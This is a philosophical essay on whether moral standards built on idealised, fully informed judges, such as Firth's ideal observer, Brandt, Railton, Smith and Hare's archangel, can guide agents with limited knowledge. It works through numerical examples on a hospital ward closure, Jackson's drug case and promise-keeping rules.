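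However, a random sample can easily miss a few people who would lose a great deal. Suppose that closing the ward would cause ten deaths, each counting as a loss of 5,000 points, while everybody else would gain 3 points on average from better care elsewhere. The deaths would be a total loss of 50,000 points, or 5 points for each person affected, so the true average is a loss of about 2. But there is about a two-in-three chance that none of the ten is in the sample. The official would then find an average gain of 3, with a margin of about 1, and close the ward. Her arithmetic would be correct, but her conclusion would be wrong because she had estimated the standard deviation from people who were all going to live. To guard against this, she has to ask the doctors who might die, a step that random sampling does not include.

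A larger sample does not correct mistakes that tend in the same direction, either. If patients on average underestimate by 2 points how much they would miss the ward, a large sample will give her an estimate that is about 2 points too low. She also cannot interview people who will fall ill in ten years, and some of the sickest patients may be unable to answer. The method also requires a common scale, which people's preferences may not provide.

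Even a perfect estimate would not satisfy Hare's condition, since 9,600 people would go unrepresented. But if the verdict depends only on a total, she could use the estimate to find the completed test's verdict. It is less clear that she could rely on an estimate if the test also had to take account of who the losers were, for instance because the town had promised the dialysis patients that the ward would stay.

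### "Ought" implies "can"

A critic might defend the third premise by appealing to the principle that "ought" implies "can": nobody ought to do something that she is unable to do. The principle, often associated with Kant, is plausible, but its bearing on standards depends on what the agent has to be able to do. Suppose a fully informed verdict is that the official ought to keep the ward open. She can do that by leaving the closure order unsigned, but she may not be able to find out that she ought to.

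Someone who does not know the combination of a safe is in a similar position. She can turn the dial to 27, then 4, then 61, and if those are the right numbers, the safe will open. Yet if we told her to open the safe, she could fairly answer that she can't. A standard based on all the facts does not violate the principle if "can" means only that she is physically able to do the act, but it often will if "can" means that she is able to do the right act knowingly.

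*Why Ideal Epistemology?* offers an account of "ought" that makes sense of both answers. The paper is about how people ought to form beliefs, but the account comes from linguistics and also covers moral uses of the word. On this account, "ought" depends on a ranking of possibilities from better to worse and on the circumstances we treat as fixed. A person ought to do something if she does it in all the best possibilities that fit those circumstances. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. But given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both sentences are true because we treat it as fixed that she will miss the deadline only in the second.

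We can describe the official in the same two ways. If we treat only her legal and physical powers as fixed, she ought to choose whatever is in fact best for the people affected. If we also treat her ignorance as fixed, she ought to do whatever works best when the person choosing knows as little as she does. "Ought" implies "can" in both cases, but "can" means something different in each. So the principle alone cannot show that a moral standard must be one that people can apply. The critic has to explain why we must treat ignorance as fixed, and where to stop, because if we also held fixed the official's laziness and her dislike of reading letters from patients, we could hardly criticise her for anything.

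A similar dispute exists about consistency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes Christopher Cherniak's example of a person who tries to check 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency. There are 2¹⁴⁰, or about 1.4 × 10⁴², ways of marking each belief true or false. (The entry gives this as the number of pairs to check, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs.) Nobody could work through 2¹⁴⁰ combinations, and some philosophers conclude that complete consistency is not a proper standard for human beings. Others keep it as an ideal and say people should come as close to it as they can.

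Following that second answer in ethics can lead to a terrible decision, though it is tempting there too. If B cannot do exactly what a fully informed judge would tell him to do, trying to come close seems the least he should do.

### One safe drug and two dangerous ones

In *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, Jackson (1991) described a doctor, Jill, whose patient, John, has a minor skin complaint. One drug will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. Of two other drugs, one would cure John and the other would kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which.

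Suppose that a complete cure is worth 10 points, that the mild drug is worth 7 after allowing for the small chance that it fails, and that John's death counts as −1,000. Jackson's argument does not depend on these exact values.

| | If the red drug is the cure | If the blue drug is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild drug | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Red drug | 10 | −1,000 | −495 |
| Blue drug | −1,000 | 10 | −495 |

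Jill should obviously give the mild drug. With these figures, the red drug would be the better choice only if she were more than 99.7 percent sure that it was the cure. But a judge who knew all the facts would tell her to give whichever drug cures John. Jill does not know which drug that is, but she knows it isn't the mild one. If she tried to do what the judge would recommend, she would have to risk John's life.

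Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, uses the case against objectivism, the view that what people ought to do depends on all the facts, including facts they don't know. He defends the view that it depends on the evidence available to them. Objectivists such as G. E. Moore answer that Jill would deserve blame for gambling, even though the mild drug is not what she ought to give. Kiesewetter replies that this leaves Jill with no guidance. Moore thought that people could act on their justified beliefs about what is objectively right, but Jill justifiably believes that giving the mild drug is objectively wrong. And if rational people intend to do what they think they ought to do, an objectivist Jill would be irrational to decide to give the mild drug, the only sensible treatment.

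An objectivist could say that Jill needs a separate rule for acting under uncertainty, and that "ought" in his sense was never meant to provide one. This reply is consistent, and it relies on Bales's distinction between a standard and a decision procedure. But it separates the two further than Bales's examples suggest. His man in the burning building hopes to hit on the act that is in fact best, whereas Jill chooses an act that she knows is not best. Kawall could say that the mild drug is justified without being right, but since Jill has made no mistake, "justified" cannot mean merely that she has an excuse for one.

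Jill still relies on part of the standard, because she has to know that death is vastly worse than an itch and that relief is nearly as good as a cure. An ideal observer who simply approved of the right act and disapproved of the rest would not give her this information, since he would disapprove of both the mild drug and the lethal one. Hare's test is better in this respect, because the strengths of preferences show how much worse one outcome is than another.

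The official may face the same kind of choice. Suppose nobody knows whether a new hospital will open nearby. Closing the ward is best if the hospital opens but will lead to deaths if it doesn't. Keeping the ward open only on weekdays might be second best in either case and still be what she ought to do on her evidence.

If "ought" depends on evidence, premise 1 of the information objection needs revising. B can ask whether he accepts, for the case in which he is A, the decision of a creditor who has made reasonable enquiries but has limited knowledge of A. To answer, he needs a view about how likely A is to be terrified in prison and how bad that would be, but he does not need to know exactly how A would feel. This is a concession to the objection, because the test then gives the verdict that fits B's evidence, which may differ from the one he would reach with full representation.

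The concession does not make the standard easy to apply. Fred Feldman argues that utilitarians who worry that their theory is impractical should not turn to expected value. The official, for example, would now need the probability of every outcome of every option, as well as each outcome's effects on people. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hajek considers rescuing objective consequentialism by using probabilities or, more simply, by counting only short-term consequences described in broad terms. He thinks that the theory's foundations are in doubt in any case. An all-facts standard compares what happens with what would have happened if the person had acted differently, but if chance affects how events turn out, there may be no single outcome that would have followed.

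Evidence-based views also have difficulties. If "ought" depended on what people believed, B could escape an obligation by refusing to believe strong evidence that A has a daughter. Kiesewetter avoids this by making "ought" depend on the evidence available to the agent. As he notes, his view is still in some tension with "ought implies can", because a person's evidence can mislead her about which acts are possible.

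Advice is harder to account for. Suppose a pharmacist who knows that the blue drug is the cure phones Jill and tells her she ought to give it. The pharmacist seems right, although on the evidence Jill had before the call, she ought to have given the mild drug. Kiesewetter tries to explain this by attending to when an "ought" applies. Jill can also see in advance that the call would be worth having. If she knew which drug was the cure, John would get 10 points instead of 7, so she should be willing to let him itch for another day to find out, provided the delay lowers his score by less than 3 points.

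## Whether a fully informed judge is a coherent idea

Philosophers who treat an impartial test as a standard hold that there is a fact about how a fully informed judge would react to A's imprisonment, whether or not B can discover it. But there is such a fact only if the description of the judge is consistent, and detailed enough to settle how he would react. Otherwise there is no verdict for B to discover, and it does not help him to be told that the test is only a standard.

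### Four idealised judges

Firth's ideal observer knows every fact except the moral ones, which the theory tries to explain by the observer's reactions. It imagines everything it knows as vividly as if it were watching it happen. It is also impartial and consistent, but otherwise a normal person.

Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, started from an actual person instead. According to *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988), Brandt called a thing good if a person would desire it after "cognitive psychotherapy". The person does this alone, using the science of his day, publicly available evidence and logic to picture, repeatedly and vividly, every fact that could change what he wants. Suppose B likes to see debtors suffer because his father taught him to despise them. If this desire would fade once he had gone over the facts about debtors often enough, it is irrational on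 Brandt's account.

*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes Brandt as saying that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repetition "would actually diminish it". The book objects that the therapy is imaginary, so there is no real difference between what would actually happen in it and what conceivably could. The objection seems too quick. A glass that falls on a stone floor could conceivably bounce, but we know that it would break. There may likewise be a fact about how a person would respond to therapy he never undergoes.

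In two papers of 1986, Railton identified a person's good with what the person "would want himself to want" if he were fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances, and made no mistakes in reasoning. His example is Lonnie, a traveller with an upset stomach who craves a glass of milk. Lonnie does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie, advising the actual one, would want him to have clear fluids. Railton then explained moral rightness in terms of what someone with full and vivid information would approve of if he counted everybody's interests equally.

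Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) asks what people would want if nobody could rationally criticise their beliefs or desires. According to Smith's restatement of the theory in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), such people's beliefs must be free of ignorance and error. Their desires must take account of what they would want if they vividly imagined the alternatives, be suitably general, and form a coherent, unified set. Two people could meet all these conditions and still want different things. Smith therefore added that a state of affairs is desirable only if everyone who met the conditions would converge on desiring it.

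These theories differ in how much information they require. Murphy (1999) points out that Brandt asked only for established facts, while Railton, like the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, asked for full information.

### How the facts reach the judge

Learning a fact can improve a desire. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) opens with the examples of a thirsty man who no longer wants a drink when he learns that it is poison, and a spectator who no longer wants a man hanged when he learns that the man is the defence attorney. How they find out hardly matters in these cases, but Velleman and Loeb pointed out a difficulty in others, where the way facts are presented can affect what people end up wanting.

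The hospital official could learn about the effects of closing the ward from a table of death rates, a film of the ward at night or a letter from a nurse, and each might leave her with a different preference even if all three were accurate. The film can make one dying patient vivid, but not a thousand people who would each be slightly less likely to fall ill if the hospital spent the money elsewhere. The order may matter too, since someone who has just read fifty letters from patients may look at the budget differently. Twenty facts can be presented in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, and the term "fully informed" does not specify which order to use.

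A judge who wants to be fully informed could try to go through the facts in every form, many times over. But the hundredth viewing of a film might bore her, and her boredom would not show that she had cared too much the first time. She could instead choose the presentation that gives each fact the influence it deserves, but she would then already need to know how much each fact matters, which she was supposed to learn from her informed reaction. This is a particular problem for Brandt, who wanted the reflection to be free of values.

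His account gives a clear answer when a desire would change in the same way under any accurate presentation of the facts. That condition probably holds for the poison and Lonnie's milk, but it may not hold for the ward.

Brandt's limit on information also causes trouble. Loeb objected that counting only the science of a person's own day makes his good depend too much on when he lives. If Lonnie lived in a century when every doctor recommended milk for an upset stomach, Brandt's method might imply that milk was good for him, even though drinking it would make him feel worse. But if we require knowledge of every truth that anyone will ever discover, we may be describing someone Lonnie could never become. Loeb thinks no single theory can satisfy both the intuitions about motivation and the intuitions about knowledge that these theories draw on.

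### An adviser who has lived every life

An adviser choosing a life for someone must take in much more than facts about milk. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, mentions choices between a religious and a secular life, between the arts and business, and between a life that develops intellect and one that develops empathy. Whichever life a person picks, she will come to value some of what it contains.

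A review by Norlin (1995) illustrates the difficulty by comparing lives to ice cream flavours. Someone can taste liquorice and then peach without becoming a different sort of person. But a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness can each be appreciated only by a certain sort of person. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to change her character to suit each, and Rosati concluded that such an adviser would have no character of her own on which to base a preference. The argument resembles Williams's about the World Agent, but it concerns only lives that a single person might lead.

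Some experiences also depend on not knowing things. A woman in a remote fishing village may be content partly because she has never thought of living anywhere else. An adviser who knows about every other life cannot be content in that way. Similarly, someone who already knew everything could not know what it is like to be surprised.

In 1994 David Sobel considered how an adviser might get around this. A post on the forum LessWrong, co-written by crazy88, describes his answer. The adviser lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and so on. At the end she regains all the memories and compares them.

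Sobel thought the last step could fail. Suppose the adviser has lived as the woman in the fishing village, a general and a nun. She may find the villager's contentment childish when she remembers it, because she has also commanded an army. She remembers that life without the outlook from which the villager valued it. Recovering the memories of so many lives at once might also drive her mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but a person who could do so might be too unlike the actual person to speak for her.

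Even a sane adviser might conclude that her actual self would be better off dead. Sobel compared this to how we might see the prospect of living with severe mental damage after an accident. The adviser is used to knowing everything, so an ordinary life might seem unbearable to her even if it is a good one.

There may also be more than one adviser, since a woman idealised at twenty may give different advice from the same woman idealised at sixty. Choosing one of them seems arbitrary. Combining their advice requires knowing how strongly each prefers what she recommends, so the problem of comparing two people's preferences arises again within a single life.

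Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible. People sometimes compare outlooks that they cannot have at the same time. Nobody can see the duck-rabbit drawing as both animals at once, but someone who has seen both can say which looks more lifelike. Former soldiers compare army life with civilian life, and immigrants compare two countries. They may get it wrong, because their present outlook colours their memories, but we don't usually dismiss their comparisons.

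Paul's examples concerned people who had not yet had an experience, whereas Sobel asks whether an adviser who has had all the experiences has any neutral way to compare them. His argument seems to show that no single outlook can include every life exactly as it seems to the person living it, but the same objection does not apply to less complete knowledge.

Rosati also asked why a person should care what her adviser wants. Norlin gives the case of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must empathise with the friends to understand how this makes them feel. The woman may have no empathy, so she may not care what the adviser wants. Similarly, a man who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate dessert just because an imaginary version of him loves it.

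This argument relies on internalism about a person's good, roughly the view that something can be good for her only if she is capable of caring about it. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments Rosati gives for internalism and thinks they all fail. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers Rosati differently, by counting people's ideals about what sort of person to be among the things that motivate them.

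The question of authority matters more for Hare than for ideal observer theory. On that theory, jailing A could be wrong even if B would not care what an observer thought. Hare's method works by changing what B is willing to prescribe, so it would fail if the fully informed person had concerns that B could not share.

### Advice instead of imitation

In *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, Shope (1978) described a mistake philosophers make when they explain one fact by what would happen if something else were true. They overlook that the imagined change may also alter the fact they are trying to explain. Shope found the mistake in accounts of knowledge and obligation, and in Rawls's definition of "good".

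The LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author describes a woman who wants to see a film but does not know when it starts. It would be good for her to look up the time, but a fully informed version of her would not want to, because she would already know it. Likewise, B ought to ask A's brother whether A has any children, but a fully informed B would have no reason to ask. If B did whatever his fully informed self would do in his place, he would never find out about the daughter.

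Railton's theory avoids the mistake because the adviser says what the actual person should do. Smith illustrated the difference in 1995 with Gary Watson's example of a squash player who has just lost and is so angry that he will hit his opponent with his racket if he goes over to shake hands. A perfectly rational version of him would shake hands calmly, but would advise the actual player to leave the court. Firth's observer also avoids the mistake, since it judges what B does without taking B's place.

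But an adviser's wishes do not necessarily show what is good for the person he advises. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an adviser who wants a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for his actual counterpart. This would suggest the adviser is perverse, not that hard work is good for the counterpart. We could require the adviser to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is the idea we were trying to define.

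Shemmer suggests that the advice must at least be reasonable, and that someone the actual person has good reason to trust could in principle see why he should accept it. He applies this to an adviser who has converted to a religion. The adviser's information permitted the conversion but did not require it, and the actual person may have no good reason to follow. Shemmer distinguishes four readings of Railton's theory and finds only one coherent and determinate. He argues that even this one conflicts with ordinary intuitions about well-being.

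An impartial test can require benevolence without being circular if it starts from an account of what is good for each person. Railton builds his theory of right and wrong this way, first defining each individual's interests and then counting them equally. Any gap in the account of individual good therefore carries over into the account of right and wrong.

### Whether someone who knows everything can decide

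An omniscient judge knows the future, including what he will do. Baker argues in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect* that such a judge cannot decide anything, because it makes no sense to deliberate about whether to do something you already know you will do.

As it stands, the argument proves too much, because people often know what they will do precisely because they have decided. Baker therefore limits it to knowledge that does not come from deliberating, such as knowledge from a brain scan or an oracle. He also allows that someone who knows from experience that he will not finish a paper, because it has no firm deadline, can still sensibly think about whether to finish it, since this time he could be wrong. An omniscient judge has no such doubts. The revised argument is:

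1. Someone who is certain that he will do something, and whose certainty does not come from deliberating, cannot rationally deliberate about whether to do it.
2. Any perfectly rational agent can deliberate about some possible act.
3. An omniscient agent has this kind of certainty about everything he will do.
4. Therefore no agent can be both perfectly rational and omniscient.

Critics reply that a prediction does not make an act inevitable. If an oracle tells me that I will mow the lawn, I may be able to leave it unmowed. Baker answers that a perfectly rational agent who knew everything would still have to reason like a fatalist.

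His main target is Smith, who cannot easily avoid the objection by requiring the agent to know only the relevant facts. Relevant facts are those that bear on what there is reason to do, but the theory tries to explain reasons by this agent's choices. If we instead call a fact relevant when learning it would change what the agent is disposed to do, then facts about the agent's own future acts may be relevant too.

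Baker leaves open whether a similar argument works against Firth and Railton. It seems weaker against Firth, whose observer reacts to an act and does not have to choose one. A father may know for certain that he will cry at his daughter's wedding and still cry. An observer could also know beforehand that it will disapprove of what B does. Railton's adviser wants something for another person, and he too can want it without deliberating.

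Hare's archangel has to choose, but to do so he needs to know only what would happen if he chose each option and how much everyone would mind. He does not need to know which option he will in fact choose, and we can specify what he does need to know without mentioning reasons. If an archangel need not be omniscient about himself, Baker's argument does not rule him out.

### How much information is enough

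Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories in which "full information" means everything there is to know about a person's options. Rosati might accept a theory in which it means everything the person is capable of knowing. When she explains how a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, she refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and has the information available to them.

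This makes the idealised judge much easier to imagine. To advise Lonnie, he has to know about dehydration and milk, but not what it is like to be a nun. To judge B's decision, he has to know about the debt, the prison, A's fear and the daughter.

The defender still has to say how much information is enough. One answer is that someone has enough when learning more would not change the verdict. This is better than requiring enough to get the right answer, which would be circular, or only as much as one person can know, which might leave out the fact that matters. Crispin Wright proposed a similar idea about truth in 1992, calling a statement superassertible if some justification for it would survive any closer examination and any further information.

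Suppose B at first knows only about the debt and the cold cells, and decides that he can accept A's imprisonment. Then he learns about A's terror and the daughter, and changes his mind. He later learns that A has a brother, that the jailer is kind and that A's door is green, and he never changes his mind again. If he would settle on the same judgment whatever order the facts came in, and however he learned them, there is a verdict even if nobody reaches the end of an infinite list of facts.

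B cannot be sure that his verdict has settled, because the next fact might be the one about the daughter. So the epistemic version of the information objection remains, but the conceptual version fails in cases where the verdict would settle. In other cases the verdict might go back and forth forever, or settle differently depending on whether the judge heard from the patients or the taxpayers first, and then there is no determinate verdict.

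How much this matters depends on how common such cases are. According to the LessWrong post, a theory that defines what is good for someone must give an unambiguous answer in every case. That seems too strict. We would distrust a definition of "heap" that specified an exact number of grains, because the ordinary idea is not that precise. Similarly, if two very different lives would each suit a young woman, there may be no fact about which would be better for her, and a theory that implied otherwise would be a worse theory. But a theory that gave no verdict about jailing A would fail in a simpler case.

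This is also a reasonable response to Sobel's many advisers. If a woman's idealised self at twenty and her idealised self at sixty would both tell her not to drink bleach, we do not have to decide which of them has more authority. If they disagree about whether she should become a nun, perhaps neither has more authority than the other.

### Whether ideal observers would agree

A test can also fail to give a verdict because two fully informed judges disagree. Norlin points out that whether judges agree is a separate question from how much they know. One could require only limited information and hold that everybody would then agree, or require full information and accept that each person would answer differently.

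Brandt argued against Firth in 1955 that two observers could satisfy every condition in Firth's definition and still react differently to the same act. His fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona gave him a possible example. In *Ethical Theory* (1959) he reported that Hopi children sometimes tied captured birds to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died, and that the adults did not object. Brandt looked for a belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain, but could not find one.

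The case shows that people who are not ideal observers can agree on the facts and still disagree morally. It does not show that ideal observers would disagree, because Firth's observer must picture a bird's pain vividly, while ordinary people can believe the bird is in pain without doing so. It is hard to test whether perfect imagination would bring people to agree.

Impartial and well-informed observers might also disagree about whether gains to some people can make up for losses to others. Suppose closing the ward would lead to ten deaths, each counting as a loss of 2,000 points, while the other 9,990 people would gain 3 points each. One observer approves because the total gain of 29,970 points exceeds the total loss of 20,000. Another disapproves because she does not think that small benefits to thousands of people can make up for ten deaths. Both know all the facts, and neither observer's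 judgment depends on who the ten people are.

Under Firth's definition, an act is right only if every ideal observer would approve of it, and wrong only if every ideal observer would disapprove. If both of these observers qualify, closing the ward is neither right nor wrong. Firth could disqualify one of them by requiring observers to care only about the total, or to give priority to those who lose most. But that would put a moral theory into the definition, and the observer's knowledge would no longer settle the question.

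Thomas Carson also thought that ideal observers could disagree, and in *The Status of Morality* (1984) he developed a relativist version of the theory. On this version, the official and a nurse can each be right by the standard of her own idealised self. But this makes their argument about the ward puzzling, since one could accept everything the other meant. Firth's version avoids this problem, because both women would be making claims about how any ideal observer would react. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory partly on the ground that it makes sense of genuine disagreement.

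Smith's 1994 theory depended even more on agreement, since on that view nothing is desirable unless all fully rational people would want it. He now thinks that his earlier route to the theory leads to "a dead end". He starts instead from the idea that an agent is a being able to find out what the world is like and to satisfy its desires in it. He argues that anyone who reflects at all can know that he is an agent, and that all agents are subject to deontological requirements, which concern how people must treat each other and are not simply requirements to bring about as much good as possible.

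Hare thought that logic and knowledge of the facts would lead everyone to utilitarianism. Smith also expects morality to follow from what it is to be a rational agent, but he expects it to be deontological. One of them may have made a mistake, but their disagreement gives us some reason to doubt that we can tell what perfectly rational people would agree on just from the fact that they are perfectly rational.

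### Why idealise at all

David Enoch raised a more general difficulty in *Why Idealize?* (2005). If I want my watch to show the correct time, I have good reason to replace a weak battery, because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever my watch showed, a weak battery could not make it wrong. Enoch applied the same reasoning to desires. If a person's desires make things good for her, it is unclear why they should have to be well informed. If informed desires are better because they more often pick out what is really good, then something other than those desires makes it good.

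Defenders could reply that idealised desires give more plausible results, but Enoch thought that many theories could be built to do that. They could also point out that people try to learn more before they trust their desires. Enoch answered that people do this because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that there is an independent truth to find. He conceded that his argument does not defeat a philosopher who openly proposes to revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel (2009) observes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that several prominent defenders of these theories had been doing that.

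Asarnow's *Review of David Sobel, From Valuing to Value* describes Sobel as both a defender and a critic of theories based on desire. Sobel offers another reason to idealise. People are often mistaken about what the things they desire would be like. Someone who wants to know which ice cream she likes best may rinse her mouth between flavours and try them in a different order. She wants her preference to be a response to the ice cream rather than to the taste of toothpaste, and is not looking for a fact about which flavour is really best. Sobel adds that nobody who wanted to rig a theory to give convenient answers would choose full information, since it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

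Enoch disagreed in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but the ice cream example seems to show that a person can have a reason to correct her desires even if only her desires make a flavour good for her. It also suggests that the correction requires her to know what the flavours taste like, but not what it is like to be a nun. So the best reason for idealising supports an adviser who understands a particular choice accurately, not an omniscient one, and most of Sobel's 1994 objection about living every life does not apply to such an adviser.

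The example is less helpful for right and wrong. B may understand perfectly what a month in prison would be like for A and still prefer to have his money. Firth made the observer impartial as well as informed, and no fact about prisons explains why its impartial reactions should count for more than B's partial ones. A defender can say, as Hare did, that impartiality is part of what people mean by a moral judgement. Or he can accept Enoch's comparison with the watch and treat an informed and impartial judge as a good detector of moral truths that do not depend on anybody's reactions. It would then matter little if a perfect detector were impossible, but he would need another account of what makes it wrong to jail A.

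## Rules for agents with limited knowledge: Hare's two levels of moral thinking

Hare thought people should settle most moral questions by following fairly simple principles they have learned, and should save the full universalizability test for choosing those principles and resolving conflicts between them. So he did not expect B to reason like an archangel. Hare (1978) explained the idea in *Moral Conflicts* through two imaginary characters, who appear again in *Moral Thinking*.

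### The archangel and the prole

The archangel has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, and no human weaknesses. In a new situation he takes in every feature at once, including the consequences of each option, and finds a prescription that he can accept whichever role he occupies. He needs no rules or moral habits. The prole, whose name comes from George Orwell's *1984*, cannot think this way even when he has plenty of time. He gets his principles from other people, through education or imitation, and relies on them completely. Hare thought that everyone resembles both, to different degrees and at different times.

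Hare called the archangel's reasoning critical thinking and the prole's intuitive thinking. Both use universal principles, but a critical principle can be as specific as the case requires, while an intuitive one has to be simple enough to learn and general enough to use again. Hare asked his audience to imagine driving a car without having learned how, working out at every moment what to do with the steering wheel and the brake.

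Hare thought people should rely on learned principles partly because they lack time and knowledge, and partly because they "cook" their moral reasoning to suit themselves. Someone in trouble easily persuades himself that a lie will do him a great deal of good and hardly hurt anyone. B wants his money, so he may easily believe that A would merely be bored in prison. More facts may not correct this belief, because he can focus mostly on the convenient ones.

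Hare still used the archangel as the standard, holding that the right act is whatever an archangel would say it was. Learned principles make up most of the decision procedure. Jordan Howard Sobel points out in *‘Objective Prescriptions’, A Possible ‘Patch’ for Universal Prescriptivism* that we should look to the archangel for advice rather than copy what he would do, as with the ideal advisers of Railton and Smith.

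Hare's division answers the practical version of the information objection, since nobody has to carry out the full test every time. It may also answer the epistemic version if people can know which principles usually lead to the archangel's verdict. It does not help with the conceptual version, because the principles have nothing to approximate if the archangel would reach no verdict.

### Observance utility and acceptance utility

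A principle that works well when people follow it can work badly when they try to follow it and fail. Its observance utility is the good that results from people following it. Its acceptance utility is the good that results from people accepting it and trying to follow it, including the effects of their mistakes and excuses.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with adultery. A principle that allows adultery when a marriage is breaking up anyway might have a higher observance utility than one that simply forbids it. But a would-be seducer who is good at making excuses will persuade himself that nearly every marriage he takes an interest in is breaking up. If there are enough men like him, the simple prohibition has the higher acceptance utility. Hare thought that very specific principles usually have the highest observance utility, while some fairly general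 ones have the highest acceptance utility.

Acceptance utility also depends on what people are willing to accept. Hare wrote that if he were as saintly as Albert Schweitzer or Mother Teresa, he might have much more exacting principles. Thomas Nagel, reviewing *Moral Thinking* for the London Review of Books, objected that this gives people's natural partiality a veto over the demands of impartiality. The objection seems right within its scope, because unwillingness is a different kind of limit from ignorance. B could decide to be less selfish even though he cannot learn everything about A by deciding to.

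However, people's unwillingness to follow a principle need not rule it out. Elstein describes an exchange in which Hare argued that people who adopt principles they cannot live up to will mostly just feel guilty. Thomas Carson replied in 1993 that if a rich person adopts a demanding principle about helping the poor and obeys it only occasionally, the benefit to the poor may still far outweigh her guilt. If so, the demanding principle has the higher acceptance utility even though she often breaks it.

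### A hundred promises

A calculation with invented figures shows how a simple rule can do better than judging each case separately. Suppose that Ruth makes 100 promises. Breaking a promise would be 5 points better than keeping it in 10 cases, and 10 points worse in the other 90. An archangel would break only those 10 promises and gain 50 points. If Ruth always keeps her promises, she neither gains nor loses points.

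Now suppose that she judges every case on its merits and is right 80 percent of the time in both kinds of case. She breaks 8 of the 10 promises she should break, and gains 40 points. But she also breaks 18 of the 90 she should keep, and loses 180 points, which leaves her with a total of −140.

| How Ruth decides | Breaks rightly (out of 10) | Breaks wrongly (out of 90) | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
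| As an archangel would | 10 | 0 | +50 |
| Always keeps her promises | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Case by case, right 80% of the time | 8 | 18 | −140 |
| Case by case, right 95% of the time | 9.5 | 4.5 | +2.5 |

To find out how accurate she has to be, let p be the probability that she judges a case correctly. Her expected total is

(10 × 5 × p) − (90 × 10 × (1 − p)) = 950p − 900.

This is zero when p = 900/950, or about 94.7 percent. Unless she is more accurate than that, she does better to keep all her promises.

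Ruth needs such high accuracy because exceptions are rare and breaking a promise wrongly does twice as much harm as breaking one rightly does good. If she is right 80 percent of the time, she will conclude that she ought to break 26 promises, but she will be right about only 8 of them, or 31 percent. She would need to be right about more than two-thirds of them for breaking them to do more good than harm.

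In Hare's terms, the principle "break a promise whenever that would do more good" has an observance utility of 50 points compared with always keeping promises, but its acceptance utility for Ruth is −140. The simpler rule, always keeping promises, will not quite achieve its observance utility either, because she may sometimes break it. But even if she gave in to temptation five times and was wrong every time, she would lose only 50 points.

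The conclusion changes if much more is at stake. Suppose breaking a promise to meet someone for lunch might save a stranger's life, which would be worth 1,000 points. If Ruth would lose only 10 points by being wrong, she should break the promise even if the chance of saving him is as low as 1 percent. A sensible rule about promises therefore has to allow exceptions in emergencies. Hare's everyday principles do, since he held that a person can break such a principle in a particular case and still accept it.

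People who judge more accurately than Ruth may do better with fewer rules. Someone who was right 97 percent of the time would gain 21.5 points by judging case by case. Hare accepted that people with different characters and circumstances should have different principles. Elstein explains that this distinguishes Hare from rule-utilitarians, who ask which rules would have the best results if nearly everybody adopted them. But a person who distorts her reasoning about promises in her own favor may also overestimate how accurately she judges.

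### Choosing the principles

Somebody has to find the figures for a calculation like Ruth's. Hare said that critical thinking must select our principles, and that if we cannot do it ourselves, we must rely on people we trust to do it. But critical thinking is what the archangel does, so Hare faces the difficulty that Bales left open. People who cannot tell which acts are right seem to have no way to judge their rules. It is also unclear how a prole could tell whom to trust.

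Hare's discussion of seat belts in his lecture suggests a reply. In a few crashes a belt makes things worse, for example when an unconscious driver would otherwise have been thrown clear of a burning car. A driver cannot know beforehand which kind of crash she will have. But if belts reduce the risk of injury in 95 percent of severe crashes and increase it in 5 percent, she should wear one. She can decide this from the available evidence about crashes in general, without knowing what her own next crash will be like. Hare thought we should choose moral principles in the same way, by weighing their good and bad effects in each kind of case according to how often such cases happen.

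Evidence about seat belts is unusually good, since researchers can count injuries and compare many crashes with and without belts. The effects of a broken promise are harder to count, and they may include a loss of trust that appears only years later. Comparisons can also mislead. If the families of jailed debtors fare badly, this may be because creditors tend to jail people who were already in the worst trouble. But if one county abolishes imprisonment for debt and a similar neighboring county does not, legislators can compare what happens to debtors, lenders and trade in the two places without knowing what prison was like for any particular man. They still need to estimate how much these effects matter to people on average, but that is easier than estimating A's own dread.

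The evidence can be rough. If Ruth is right 80 percent of the time, always keeping her promises is the better policy as long as fewer than a third of them are ones she should break, so nobody has to know whether the figure is 10 percent or 20 percent. If it is 10 percent, the rule would still be better even if each wrongly broken promise did only about 2.3 points of harm instead of 10. Choosing the rule therefore takes much less information than judging every promise correctly.

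Universalizability can reveal some of Ruth's mistakes even if no one knows the right answers, so it can set an upper limit on her accuracy, which looks like the hardest figure to obtain. Suppose she judges 100 disputes about promises twice, some months apart, first as the person who made the promise and then as the person who received it, with everything else the same. If she says the promise ought to be kept in one version and broken in the other, at least one of her verdicts is wrong. If this happens in 40 disputes, at least 40 of her 200 verdicts are wrong, so she is right at most 80 percent of the time. Even 11 reversals would put her below the accuracy she needs.

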